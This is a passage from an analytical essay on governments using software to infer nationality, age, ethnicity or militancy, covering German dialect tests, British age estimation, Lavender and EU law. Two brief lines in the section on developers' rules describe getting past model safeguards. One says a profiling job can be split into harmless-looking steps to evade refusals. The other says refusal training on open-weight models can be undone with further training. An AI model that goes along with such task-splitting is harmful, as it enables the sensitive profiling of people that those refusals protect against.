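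The office added Pashto to its dialect recognition software in July 2022 and dropped it the following April. Mark Liberman, who directs the American centre that supplied most of the training data, told AlgorithmWatch that drawing clear lines between spoken Persian, Dari and Pashto was "probably pretty much hopeless" (*The BAMF's controversial dialect recognition software*). A German university evaluated the software in 2024, but the results were still unpublished in June 2026.

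The government maintains that a result is only an indication, not proof. An applicant can respond to it at the asylum hearing, and in exceptional cases the office can commission an expert to analyse a new recording. But the office cannot say how much weight its officials give the result, and an applicant without papers may have little other evidence.

Applicants can also take a refusal to court. According to the Bundesregierung's *Ergänzende Informationen zur Asylstatistik für das Jahr 2025* (2026), they challenged 71 per cent of negative decisions between January and November 2025. The courts granted some form of protection in about 15 per cent of the cases they decided on the merits. Courts can therefore correct a wrong decision. But Verfassungsblog found no pending case about the software itself, and applicants cannot find out how it reached a result.

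### Britain's DNA and isotope pilot

In September 2009 the UK Border Agency began testing whether bodily samples could reveal asylum seekers' nationality. It suspected that some people who claimed to be fleeing Somalia came from neighbouring countries. The Institute of Race Relations reported that staff would take hair and nail samples from people they believed were lying about their nationality, and would also collect DNA. The agency described the tests as voluntary, but applicants might reasonably have worried that refusing would look suspicious.

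Neither test measures nationality. DNA reflects ancestry, and ethnic Somalis live on both sides of the border with Kenya. The geneticist David Balding, quoted by Boing Boing (2009), said that "genes don't respect national borders". The isotope test measures the proportions of heavier and lighter forms of the same element in hair and nails, which depend partly on local food and water. But hair and nails keep growing, so a sample reflects only the recent past, and a Somali who had spent a year in a Kenyan refugee camp might test as Kenyan.

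*Suspect Technologies*, a study of the project, traces how the methods and thinking behind it moved from policing to asylum. Police compare a blood stain with a suspect's DNA to identify one person, whereas the agency was trying to assign people to countries. After scientists criticised the pilot, the agency dropped the tests and suspended its internal review without explanation, according to the Center for Genetics and Society.

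### Estimating asylum seekers' ages from faces

Britain plans to use software to help decide whether asylum seekers are children. The Home Office's *Facial age estimation* (2026) says the department is testing the technology in 2026 and intends to introduce it at the border in 2027. A model trained on photographs of people of known ages estimates a person's age from their face but does not identify them.

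The software would support a decision that officers already make. When someone without documents claims to be a child, two officers can treat them as an adult if each independently judges that their appearance and demeanour "very strongly suggest" they are significantly over 18. Otherwise the person goes to a local authority as a child, and social workers may assess their age more thoroughly.

The Home Office says that even the best age-estimation systems have an average error of about 2.5 years around the ages of 16 to 18. The investigative organisation Lighthouse Reports obtained an internal Home Office evaluation from April 2025 that tested seven algorithms on 2.5 million images. The best supplier's software estimated 17-year-olds, on average, to be over 18. Its average error for girls from sub-Saharan Africa was 4.6 years, enough to make a 14-year-old look like an adult. In 2025, officials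 questioned the ages of more sub-Saharan Africans than of any other group.

Lighthouse separately analysed American government tests of software from Cognitec, the German company supplying Britain's algorithm. The software classified more than two-thirds of 16-year-olds as over 18 in webcam photos taken by border officers, and more than a third in better photos from immigration offices.

One remedy is to treat people as adults only if their estimated age is well above 18. This protects more children but lets more adults into services for children. Errors also remain much more common for some groups than others. With a threshold of 18, the software was more than twice as likely to mistake a 16-year-old West African for an adult as a 16-year-old Eastern European. A threshold of 24 lowered the risk for both, but the error was then more than ten times as likely for the West African. The Home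 Office's guide does not set a threshold.

Officers already make many mistakes without the software. *Classified Before Heard* (Jha, 2026) cites an official inspection of 100 age decisions from 2023–24. Local authorities later decided the ages of 29 people whom the Home Office had treated as adults, and found that 22 were children. Doubtful cases are probably more likely to reach a local authority, so these figures don't give the officers' overall error rate. Still, the software should be compared with these officers rather than with perfection.

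A tool that is often wrong could still help if a low estimate made officers hesitate before sending a child to adult accommodation, but officers who already suspected someone could also use a high estimate to justify their suspicion. The Home Office presents the tool as a check on officers' judgement. But Alex Norris, the border security minister, emphasised catching adults who lie about their age, according to EIN's *Home Office awards contract, plans 2027 implementation for using AI*. Some adults do lie, and placing them with children is a risk.

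Young people have no right to appeal the officers' first decision. They can ask for judicial review, in which a court considers whether the decision was lawful, but by then they may be living with adult strangers or in detention. Outside scrutiny has also been limited. The Home Office disbanded its scientific advisory committee on age assessment just before announcing the plan. Tim Cole, a medical statistician who sat on the committee, told Lighthouse Reports in *Asylum by Algorithm* that he suspected ministers knew its members "would have been quite damning about it". The department has since commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to review its tests. In October 2026, the campaign group Foxglove complained in *Email Shabana Mahmood* that the home secretary was refusing to publish the plan's impact assessments.

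### Maharashtra's speech tool

The Indian state of Maharashtra is developing a speech test with a less plausible linguistic basis than Germany's. Gupta (2026), in *Maharashtra, IIT Bombay Plans AI-Based Language Tool To Flag Suspected Bangladeshi Nationals*, reported in January that the state and IIT Bombay, a leading engineering institute, planned software that would analyse speech patterns, tone and word choice to help police screen for Bangladeshis and Rohingya living there illegally. The chief minister, Devendra Fadnavis, put its reliability at about 60 per cent.

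Bengali is a major language on both sides of the India-Bangladesh border. Researchers told the Indian news site Scroll that people in neighbouring Indian and Bangladeshi districts speak alike, and that millions who moved to India after Partition in 1947 and Bangladesh's war of independence in 1971 kept their dialects. Even a test that identified every dialect correctly would confuse an Indian from a border village with a Bangladeshi from the next village.

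At 60 per cent accuracy, the tool would be almost useless even if dialect did match nationality. Suppose police tested 10,000 Bengali speakers, 500 of them Bangladeshi, and the tool was right 60 per cent of the time for both groups. It would flag 300 Bangladeshis and 3,800 Indians. About 7 per cent of the people flagged would be Bangladeshi, compared with 5 per cent of everyone tested.

Police have expelled Indian citizens without such a tool. In June 2025 officers in Maharashtra detained four men from West Bengal and pushed them into Bangladesh, and the authorities later brought them back. Scroll reported that police in several states had broken the central government's rules by giving people no time or opportunity to prove their citizenship. In those conditions, a person flagged by the tool could find it very hard to contest the flag.

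Maharashtra already has police looking for Bangladeshis, with five officers assigned to the search at every Mumbai station, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *Maha Govt. Plans Statewide Crackdown On Bangladeshi Infiltration*. In December 2026, the Marathi newspaper Prahaar's *Devendra Fadnavis* (2026) reported the adoption of voice recognition for the search and 3,047 deportations in three years. Prahaar had reported 3,541 deportations in two and a half years that June, so either the totals count different things or at least one is wrong. It is unclear whether police have used the voice tool on suspects.

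### Mobile Fortify in Minnesota

Mobile Fortify, a phone app used by American immigration agents, identifies people rather than inferring traits from their faces. An agent photographs someone's face, and the app searches government databases for pictures of the same person. Any immigration status it returns comes from a record.

The app can still be wrong, and searching a large database increases the risk. If the software mistakes one stranger for another once in a million comparisons, searching 100 million photographs would produce about 100 false matches. Operators therefore need a much stricter threshold, which makes the software miss more of the people who are in the database. If someone's photo is not in the database, any match will be to another person who looks similar.

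Agents also make their own inference when they choose whom to scan. Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026), in *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push*, describe the app's use in Operation Metro Surge, which brought thousands of federal agents to Minnesota. They write that agents racially profiled residents, targeted people at protests, and went to places they assumed immigrants used. Agents did not know people's status when they approached them, so they collected information about American citizens too. Gurmu and her co-authors also note that facial recognition has historically been less accurate for darker-skinned people.

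Minneapolis estimates that the operation led to 4,000 arrests, but this total does not separate out those that began with a scan. The consequences of a false match depend on whether agents will accept other evidence. In October 2025 Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, told the news site 404 Media that immigration officials had called a match a "definitive" determination of status. He said they had told the committee that an officer could ignore a person's birth certificate if the app indicated that the person was not a citizen.

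### Linked records and screened opinions

Agents can scan only people they have already met. To find others, the Trump administration turned to other departments' records. In March 2025 the president ordered agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified data, on the grounds that "information silos" concealed waste and fraud. The following month the tax authority agreed to give Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) the addresses of certain people under criminal investigation, including some who had ignored deportation orders. Many immigrants without legal status file tax returns, so the tax authority may have a recent address that ICE lacks.

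In May 2025 a federal judge, Dabney Friedrich, declined to block the agreement to share taxpayers' addresses with ICE. ICE then requested the addresses of about 1.28 million people, and the IRS supplied roughly 47,000. In November another judge, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, halted the sharing after finding that the IRS had broken confidentiality law. The law requires ICE to provide an address for each taxpayer it asks about, and ICE had often failed to do so properly. This requirement limits the use of tax records to find people whose whereabouts the government does not know.

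Health records led to a similar dispute. In August 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria temporarily barred immigration officers from using data on people in the suing states who were enrolled in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. In December he allowed them to receive basic details such as addresses and immigration status, but not medical information. None of this sharing requires artificial intelligence. It resembles the Census Bureau's release of Japanese Americans' names in 1943, except that courts reviewed the sharing while it was happening.

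In March 2025 the news outlet Axios reported that the US State Department would use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders, in a programme called "Catch and Revoke". The reviews would look for apparent support for Hamas or other groups the United States considers terrorist. Officials argued that a visa is a privilege and that the government can withdraw it from people who support terrorism or disrupt universities. A post shows what someone has said, but software that classifies its author as a supporter of Hamas has to infer a belief, and may mistake sympathy for Palestinian civilians for support for Hamas.

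Officials gave no error rate when the programme became public. Testimony at a trial in July 2025 suggests that they found many of their targets more simply, from a list. A senior Homeland Security official said that analysts had worked through more than 5,000 names, most of them from Canary Mission, a website that profiles people it accuses of hatred of Israel or Jews. In September Judge William Young ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by targeting non-citizens for deportation over their political views. The case concerned the policy, regardless of whether software or a website had supplied the names.

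### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described an Israeli army system called Lavender in *+972 Magazine* and its Hebrew-language partner, *Local Call*. He based his account on interviews with six intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza, which began after Hamas and other armed groups attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. The officers said that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. It was trained on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and looked for similar behaviour in other people, such as belonging to a chat group with a known militant or changing phones often. Early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspects.

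The officers said that staff had checked a random sample of several hundred marked people and found that about 90 per cent were connected to the armed groups. Because this is a percentage of the people marked, it already accounts for how rare militants are in the population. If it held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 would have had no such connection. The true number could differ, because officers reportedly changed the threshold from day to day and disagreed about how close a connection had to be to count. One said that the training data had included civil defence workers, which would have made other civil defence workers look like militants.

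The officers described very little human review. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly checking that the target was a man. A second system alerted the army when a marked man entered his family home, and the officers said the army often bombed him there. They said that in the first weeks, commanders allowed a strike on a junior militant to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians. A man on the list could not contest his score and would not normally know he had one.

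The army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence, and said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the requirements of international law and army directives. The officers' account conflicts with the army's on whether the software generated suspects or only organised information about them. The officers spoke anonymously, and outsiders cannot examine the system. But the officers' accounts are detailed, and the army's general rules are not strong evidence of what its staff did under pressure.

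### Finding people or justifying choices

The systems differ greatly in whether they give a state new people to pursue.

| System | Does it find people officials could not otherwise find? | Main contribution |
|---|---|---|
| German dialect test | No. Applicants have come forward. | A reason to doubt or believe their account. |
| British DNA and isotope pilot | No. Staff chose people they already suspected. | Apparent scientific support for that suspicion. |
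| British age estimation | No. The person is in front of an officer. | A number to set against the officer's impression. |
| Maharashtra's speech tool | Probably not, if police use it on people they have stopped. | A quick ground for further investigation. |
| Mobile Fortify | Not at first, though it can reveal who a stranger is. | A name and an immigration record. |
| Linked American records | Yes, when they supply a current address. | The means to reach someone at home. |
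| Opinion screening | It could, but a website supplied many names. | Speed in searching thousands of accounts. |
| Lavender | Yes, by the officers' account; the army denies it. | A much longer list and faster approval. |

The main danger of the asylum tests is that a weak result will make an official's suspicion look objective. The police in Maharashtra may need accuracy least, since some have expelled people without waiting for proof.

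American record linking can find people very effectively without inferring anything. Of these systems, only Lavender appears to have used an inferred trait to add large numbers of new people to a list of targets. According to Abraham's sources, the army had previously reserved this kind of targeting for senior commanders, whom analysts investigated individually. After 7 October it decided to include militants of every rank, and it turned to Lavender because analysts could not investigate tens of thousands of people individually. If that account is right, commanders first decided to widen the targeting, and the software then made it feasible.

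## Which safeguards have held, and which inference gets around

Seltzer and Anderson group the protections against misuse of population data into five kinds: leaving out sensitive questions, blurring the data, dividing control over the files, secrecy laws and professional ethics. They think few of these are absolute. A safeguard makes misuse cost more money or cause more political trouble. A government that cannot get the data may still expel or kill people, but it will probably do so less efficiently, which may save lives.

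### Leaving the question out

The surest protection is never to record the trait. Seltzer and Anderson, citing a personal communication, report that the Dutch authorities removed religion from the population register shortly after the Second World War. They make the same claim about the census, which cannot be right, because the Dutch censuses of 1947, 1960 and 1971 all asked about religion. People who remembered how the occupiers had used the register protested against the 1971 census, and the Netherlands has not held a door-to-door census since.

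France's act of 6 January 1978 went further by prohibiting computer storage of personal data that revealed, "directly or indirectly", someone's racial origins, union membership, or political, philosophical or religious opinions. It allowed exceptions if the person agreed or if the government issued a decree in the public interest. In 2008 the government used such a decree to create EDVIGE, an intelligence file that could include people as young as 13 and, in exceptional cases, details of their health or sex life. Public protest, including a petition signed by more than 200,000 people, led the government to withdraw the decree that November.

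Software can sometimes infer a trait that officials left out of their records, as it has inferred race from X-rays. It needs other data related to the trait, and examples of people whose trait is already known. A state that has never recorded religion has no such examples of its own, but it could use a congregation's membership list. The model would then reproduce that list's omissions. A model trained on synagogue records from Nazi Germany, for example, might have missed many Christians with Jewish grandparents, especially those with common German surnames.

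The main argument against leaving the question out is that minorities need data to prove discrimination. Inference can help them. American regulators have estimated borrowers' race from their surnames and neighbourhoods to check whether lenders charge some groups more. Estimates that are wrong about many individuals can still give a useful average over thousands of loans, but a police officer looking for one person needs the guess about that person to be right. The method still requires an estimate for each borrower, though, and a government could demand those estimates.

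The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amends the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, offers a narrower solution. Organisations may exceptionally use sensitive data to find and correct bias in an AI system, but only if synthetic or anonymised data would not work. They must restrict access to the data, may not share the data with anyone else, and must delete the data once they have corrected the bias. The list therefore exists for a limited time, and the organisation holding it has no power of arrest unless it is a police force.

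### Samples, noise and divided files

A survey of one household in a hundred can measure a minority's size without listing most of its members. Seltzer and Anderson note that even large national surveys, which usually interview clusters of neighbouring households, are of little use for locating a group. A sample spread evenly across a census could be more dangerous if the agency published results for small areas.

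Agencies can also add errors on purpose, for instance by swapping answers between records or reversing some at random. Suppose 3 per cent of a million people have a trait, and the agency reverses a quarter of the answers at random. The file would mark 22,500 people correctly as having the trait and 242,500 wrongly. The agency knows how often it reversed the answers, so it can still calculate the true total. A police force that seized the file would find 265,000 people marked as having the trait, but only 8.5 per cent of them would have it.

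Machine learning weakens both protections. A sample may list only one in a hundred members of a minority, but those few could be enough to train a model that estimates how likely everyone else is to belong to it. Random errors make training harder but don't prevent it, since they tend to average out over many records. To apply the model, the government would also need the survey file to include details it holds for the whole population, such as surnames, birthplaces or jobs, so removing those details from the file helps protect people who never answered the survey.

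Neither method has been tested under conditions like the German occupation of the Netherlands. Swapping answers would probably not have protected Japanese Americans in 1942. If the Census Bureau had exchanged a few records between neighbouring blocks, its maps would still have shown the Army which districts to clear.

Dividing control is an older idea. Seltzer and Anderson describe one survey whose organisers kept answers and names in separate files. They stored a third file, which linked the two, in a foreign country, where domestic courts could not order them to hand it over. This works only if the answers alone do not identify people. AI agents apparently named nine of 33 scientists from redacted interviews without a linking file.

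The Dutch now deliberately keep their population register decentralised, but the historical evidence for this safeguard is discouraging. Local control slows a government down only if some local officials refuse to cooperate. In 1941 Dutch municipalities compiled lists of their Jewish residents on the security police's orders. In Rwanda, commune offices held the registers and sent monthly returns, classified by ethnicity, to the prefecture and the capital.

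### Secrecy laws

Legal confidentiality seems to work well in normal times, according to Seltzer and Anderson, but governments can change the law or ignore it in a crisis. The United States set census secrecy aside in both world wars. A page on wartime confidentiality hosted by the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee lists a later change, section 508 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It let the Attorney General seek individual records from national education surveys in terrorism investigations but, unlike the wartime laws, required a court order.

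The strongest legal safeguard came from a peacetime court. West Germany planned a census for April 1983 and meant to use the answers to correct the municipal registers of residents. Many people remembered that the Nazi census cards had ended up in the police registration offices, and they organised a boycott. The Federal Constitutional Court suspended the census two weeks before it was due. In December the judges allowed the counting but struck down the comparison with the registers. They ruled that people have a right, which the court called informational self-determination, to decide how others use their personal data. The government held a revised census in 1987.

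The judges reasoned that once computers can link data, no piece of information is trivial. This reasoning fits trait inference well, because a harmless fact about someone can become dangerous when combined with others. But the ruling protected people from a government that obeyed its courts, and no German government has since tried to override it in a war.

### When a guess counts as sensitive data

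The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to data revealing traits such as religion, health and sexual orientation. Organisations may not use such data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. For years it was unclear whether these rules covered data that did not state a trait but let someone infer it.

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) settled much of this on 1 August 2022 in *Case C-184/20 Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija*. Lithuania required the heads of publicly funded organisations to declare their private interests, including the name of a spouse or partner, and published parts of the declarations online. The form did not ask about sexual orientation, but a reader could infer it from a man's name beside his husband's. The court concluded that publication was "liable to disclose indirectly the sexual orientation" of the people named,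 as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons. The rule extends to anything a reader can learn by "comparison or deduction", according to a passage quoted in *A view from Brussels*, a commentary from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

In 2023 the CJEU applied the same reasoning to Meta, which linked people's visits to other websites with their Facebook accounts. Such data count as sensitive if they can reveal a protected trait, whether the user's or somebody else's. Baker McKenzie's *Sensitive data under the CJEU's spotlight* adds that it makes no difference whether the company meant to learn the trait, or whether the revealed information is correct. The last point matters for software because a man whom a model wrongly labels as gay may need protection as much as one it labels correctly.

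Taylor Wessing's *What does the recent CJEU decision in Schrems v Meta mean* describes a case similar to the experiments with Facebook likes. The privacy campaigner Max Schrems received adverts aimed at gay men, although he had not put his orientation on his Facebook profile. He had mentioned it at a public panel in 2019. The CJEU held in 2024 that this remark did not allow Meta to use other data about his orientation from outside its platform.

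According to the IAPP commentary, if a shopping list can reveal a religion, then almost all personal data may be sensitive, and companies would need consent for so much that they might ignore the rule. The European Commission, the EU's executive, considered limiting the extra protection to data that reveal a trait directly, which would have undone much of the 2022 ruling. The proposal appeared in a leaked draft of its 2025 plan to simplify digital law, but the Commission dropped it. Newman (2025), in *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*, reports that Anu Talus, who chaired the group of European data protection authorities, was "quite relieved".

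The rest of the GDPR proposal was still going through the EU's legislative process in July 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights network EDRi, says that an early compromise text from member states removed a plan to weaken the rules on automated decisions. EDRi still saw dangers in what remained.

These rulings bind companies and most public bodies, but governments can get around them. A national law can allow the use of sensitive data for reasons of substantial public interest, and the GDPR does not apply to national security. A separate directive covers police work. It prohibits profiling that discriminates on the basis of sensitive data, but lets police use such data where strictly necessary. China's privacy rules also give some categories of data extra protection, as Engelmann and Nissenbaum point out, so a list of protected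 categories is not enough to restrain a state.

### What the AI Act bans

Since 2 February 2025 the AI Act has banned some kinds of trait inference outright. Article 5(1)(g) prohibits selling or using AI systems that sort individuals by their biometric data to infer any of the following:

- race
- political opinions
- trade union membership
- religious or philosophical beliefs
- sex life
- sexual orientation

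The AI Act's list is shorter than the GDPR's, which also covers ethnic origin and health. A seller cannot escape the ban by showing that the software is inaccurate, because the *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* cover a system that merely "claims to be capable" of inferring race from a voice. The guidelines, published in February 2025, do not bind courts.

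Biometric data include a person's face, voice, gait, DNA and typing rhythm, but not what the person types. The guidelines also exclude clothes, accessories and social media activity. The ban therefore covers software that guesses a woman's religion from her face, but not software that guesses it from her headscarf or her posts. Sorting people by skin colour is also allowed under the ban, although inferring their race is not. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes a risk that designers will avoid naming a sensitive trait while producing much the same result. South African officials similarly used hair or choice of sport as a proxy for race.

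The ban has two main exceptions. It does not cover a feature that is a minor part of another commercial service and technically necessary to it, such as a filter that shows shoppers how a product would look on them. It also exempts the labelling or filtering of lawfully obtained biometric datasets, for example to check that a training set represents every group. Alongside this second exception, the text also exempts "categorising of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". The guidelines give modest examples, such as sorting images by eye colour or scars to identify victims of child abuse. A police force could argue that the wording permits much more, and a court would have to decide.

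The table applies the ban to systems like those in earlier sections, as if someone offered or used them in the EU.

| System | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual orientation from a face | Yes | The data are biometric and the trait is on the list. |
| Camera alarm for Uyghur faces | Probably | It depends on whether "race" includes ethnic groups and how far the police exception goes. |
| Country of origin from dialect | Probably not | Voice counts as biometric, but nationality is not on the list. |
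| Political party from comments | No | Text is not biometric. |
| Criminality from a face | Not by this ban | A separate ban covers predicting crime solely from profiling or personality traits. |
| Military target lists | No | The Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. |

Companies that break the bans face fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Future of Privacy Forum describes enforcement as highly fragmented. By April 2026 nobody had reported a formal enforcement action over a prohibited practice, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026). Companies may have been obeying the bans, or regulators may have barely started investigating.

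The amendments of July 2026 left the ban on biometric categorisation unchanged. They added bans on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent and on those that produce child sexual abuse material. Both new bans were due to take effect on 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). The European Union also postponed the rules for many high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027. These systems include biometric systems that sort people by sensitive traits but fall outside the categorisation ban, and many tools for policing and migration.

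### Codes and refusals

Statisticians have written their own rules too. The International Statistical Institute adopted a declaration on ethics in the 1980s, and a United Nations commission adopted principles for official statistics in 1994. Roger Jowell, who chaired the committee behind the institute's declaration, thought its main purpose was to educate. Seltzer and Anderson think such codes can stop people from drifting into harmful work out of enthusiasm for it, and can give staff a standard to unite behind when the law fails, but they cite no case in which a code prevented a misuse.

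The evidence for plain refusal is better. In June 1942 the mayors of greater Brussels declined to hand out yellow stars, and the city's police largely stayed out of that summer's round-ups, while Antwerp's police took part. Jews survived at a much higher rate in Brussels than in Antwerp, which is consistent with refusal having helped, though the cities differed in other ways. The refusal also came late, since Brussels officials had registered their Jewish residents in 1940.

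Engineers have also tried refusing. In 2018 thousands of Google employees objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. Google let the contract lapse, and the Pentagon continued the project with other companies. Refusal works best when a government needs many people and cannot easily replace them. With an AI agent that compiles a file on someone in six minutes, a government needs fewer analysts, so fewer people are in a position to refuse, although it still needs people to make the arrests.

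### Developers' rules and downloadable models

AI companies that run models on their own servers can set rules for their customers and close the accounts of those who break them. Anthropic's policy of June 2024 prohibited biometric categorisation in almost the same words as the AI Act, and also banned scoring people's trustworthiness. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 went further and prohibited inferring sensitive attributes from behaviour and personal traits as well as from biometric data. On its face, that covers guessing someone's religion from forum posts, which the AI Act's ban does not.

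A company can enforce such rules only if it notices the violation. Image models refuse most direct questions about a stranger's sexuality, but a customer can split a profiling job into steps that each look harmless, as researchers did with Gemini.

Open-weight models are harder to control. The developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so anyone can run the model on their own computers. The developer cannot see how they use it or cut off their access. Meta's licence for its Llama models forbids inferring sensitive information about people unless the user has a legal right to, but a government can pass a law giving itself that right. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under a licence with no restrictions on use.

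A developer has to take most safeguards for an open-weight model before release, because afterwards it can improve the next version but cannot recall the copies. It can train the model to refuse to guess sensitive traits, although researchers have repeatedly undone such training with a little more training. It can also leave photographs labelled with those traits out of the training data. This would make guesses from faces harder but would do little about guesses from text, because a model trained to interpret what people write will also learn to detect clues about who they are. Finally, the developer can test how easily others could restore an ability it has removed, and can decide not to publish the weights.

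The new EU ban on sexual images suggests what a legal duty could look like. It applies to a general image generator if such images are a foreseeable result and the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent them. Providers, including those that release open-source systems, must also respond to reported misuse as far as is reasonable given how they released the system. The ban on biometric categorisation imposes no such duty. The European Commission reads it as covering only systems whose objective is to infer a listed trait, so it probably does not cover the provider of a general chatbot that can infer one. It may still cover a customer who uses the chatbot for that purpose.

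### Forged cards and burnt registers

People at risk have also resisted registers directly. In the occupied Netherlands, the resistance produced tens of thousands of forged identity cards, but police who suspected a card could check it against the records in the registry. On 27 March 1943 a group led by the artists Willem Arondeus and Gerrit van der Veen entered the Amsterdam population registry disguised as policemen, drugged the guards and set off explosives among the filing cabinets. Sympathetic firemen then soaked many of the cards that had not burned.

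The attack destroyed about 15 per cent of the records, and the Germans executed twelve men for it. By then they had deported about half of the Jews they would eventually take from the Netherlands. In April 1944, at the resistance's request, British aircraft bombed the building in The Hague that held the central copies of the identity card records. About 60 people died, most of them office workers. Nobody has established how many lives either attack saved, but both made forged cards harder to detect.

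A modern state keeps backups, so destroying one building would achieve much less. A forged card is a poor defence against inference because it changes a person's official record but not their phone contacts or old posts. Someone who wants to mislead the software has to change their behaviour or stop producing data. Silence works against software that reads public comments, but less well when the state treats silence as evidence, as the police in Xinjiang did when they flagged people who had given up their smartphones.
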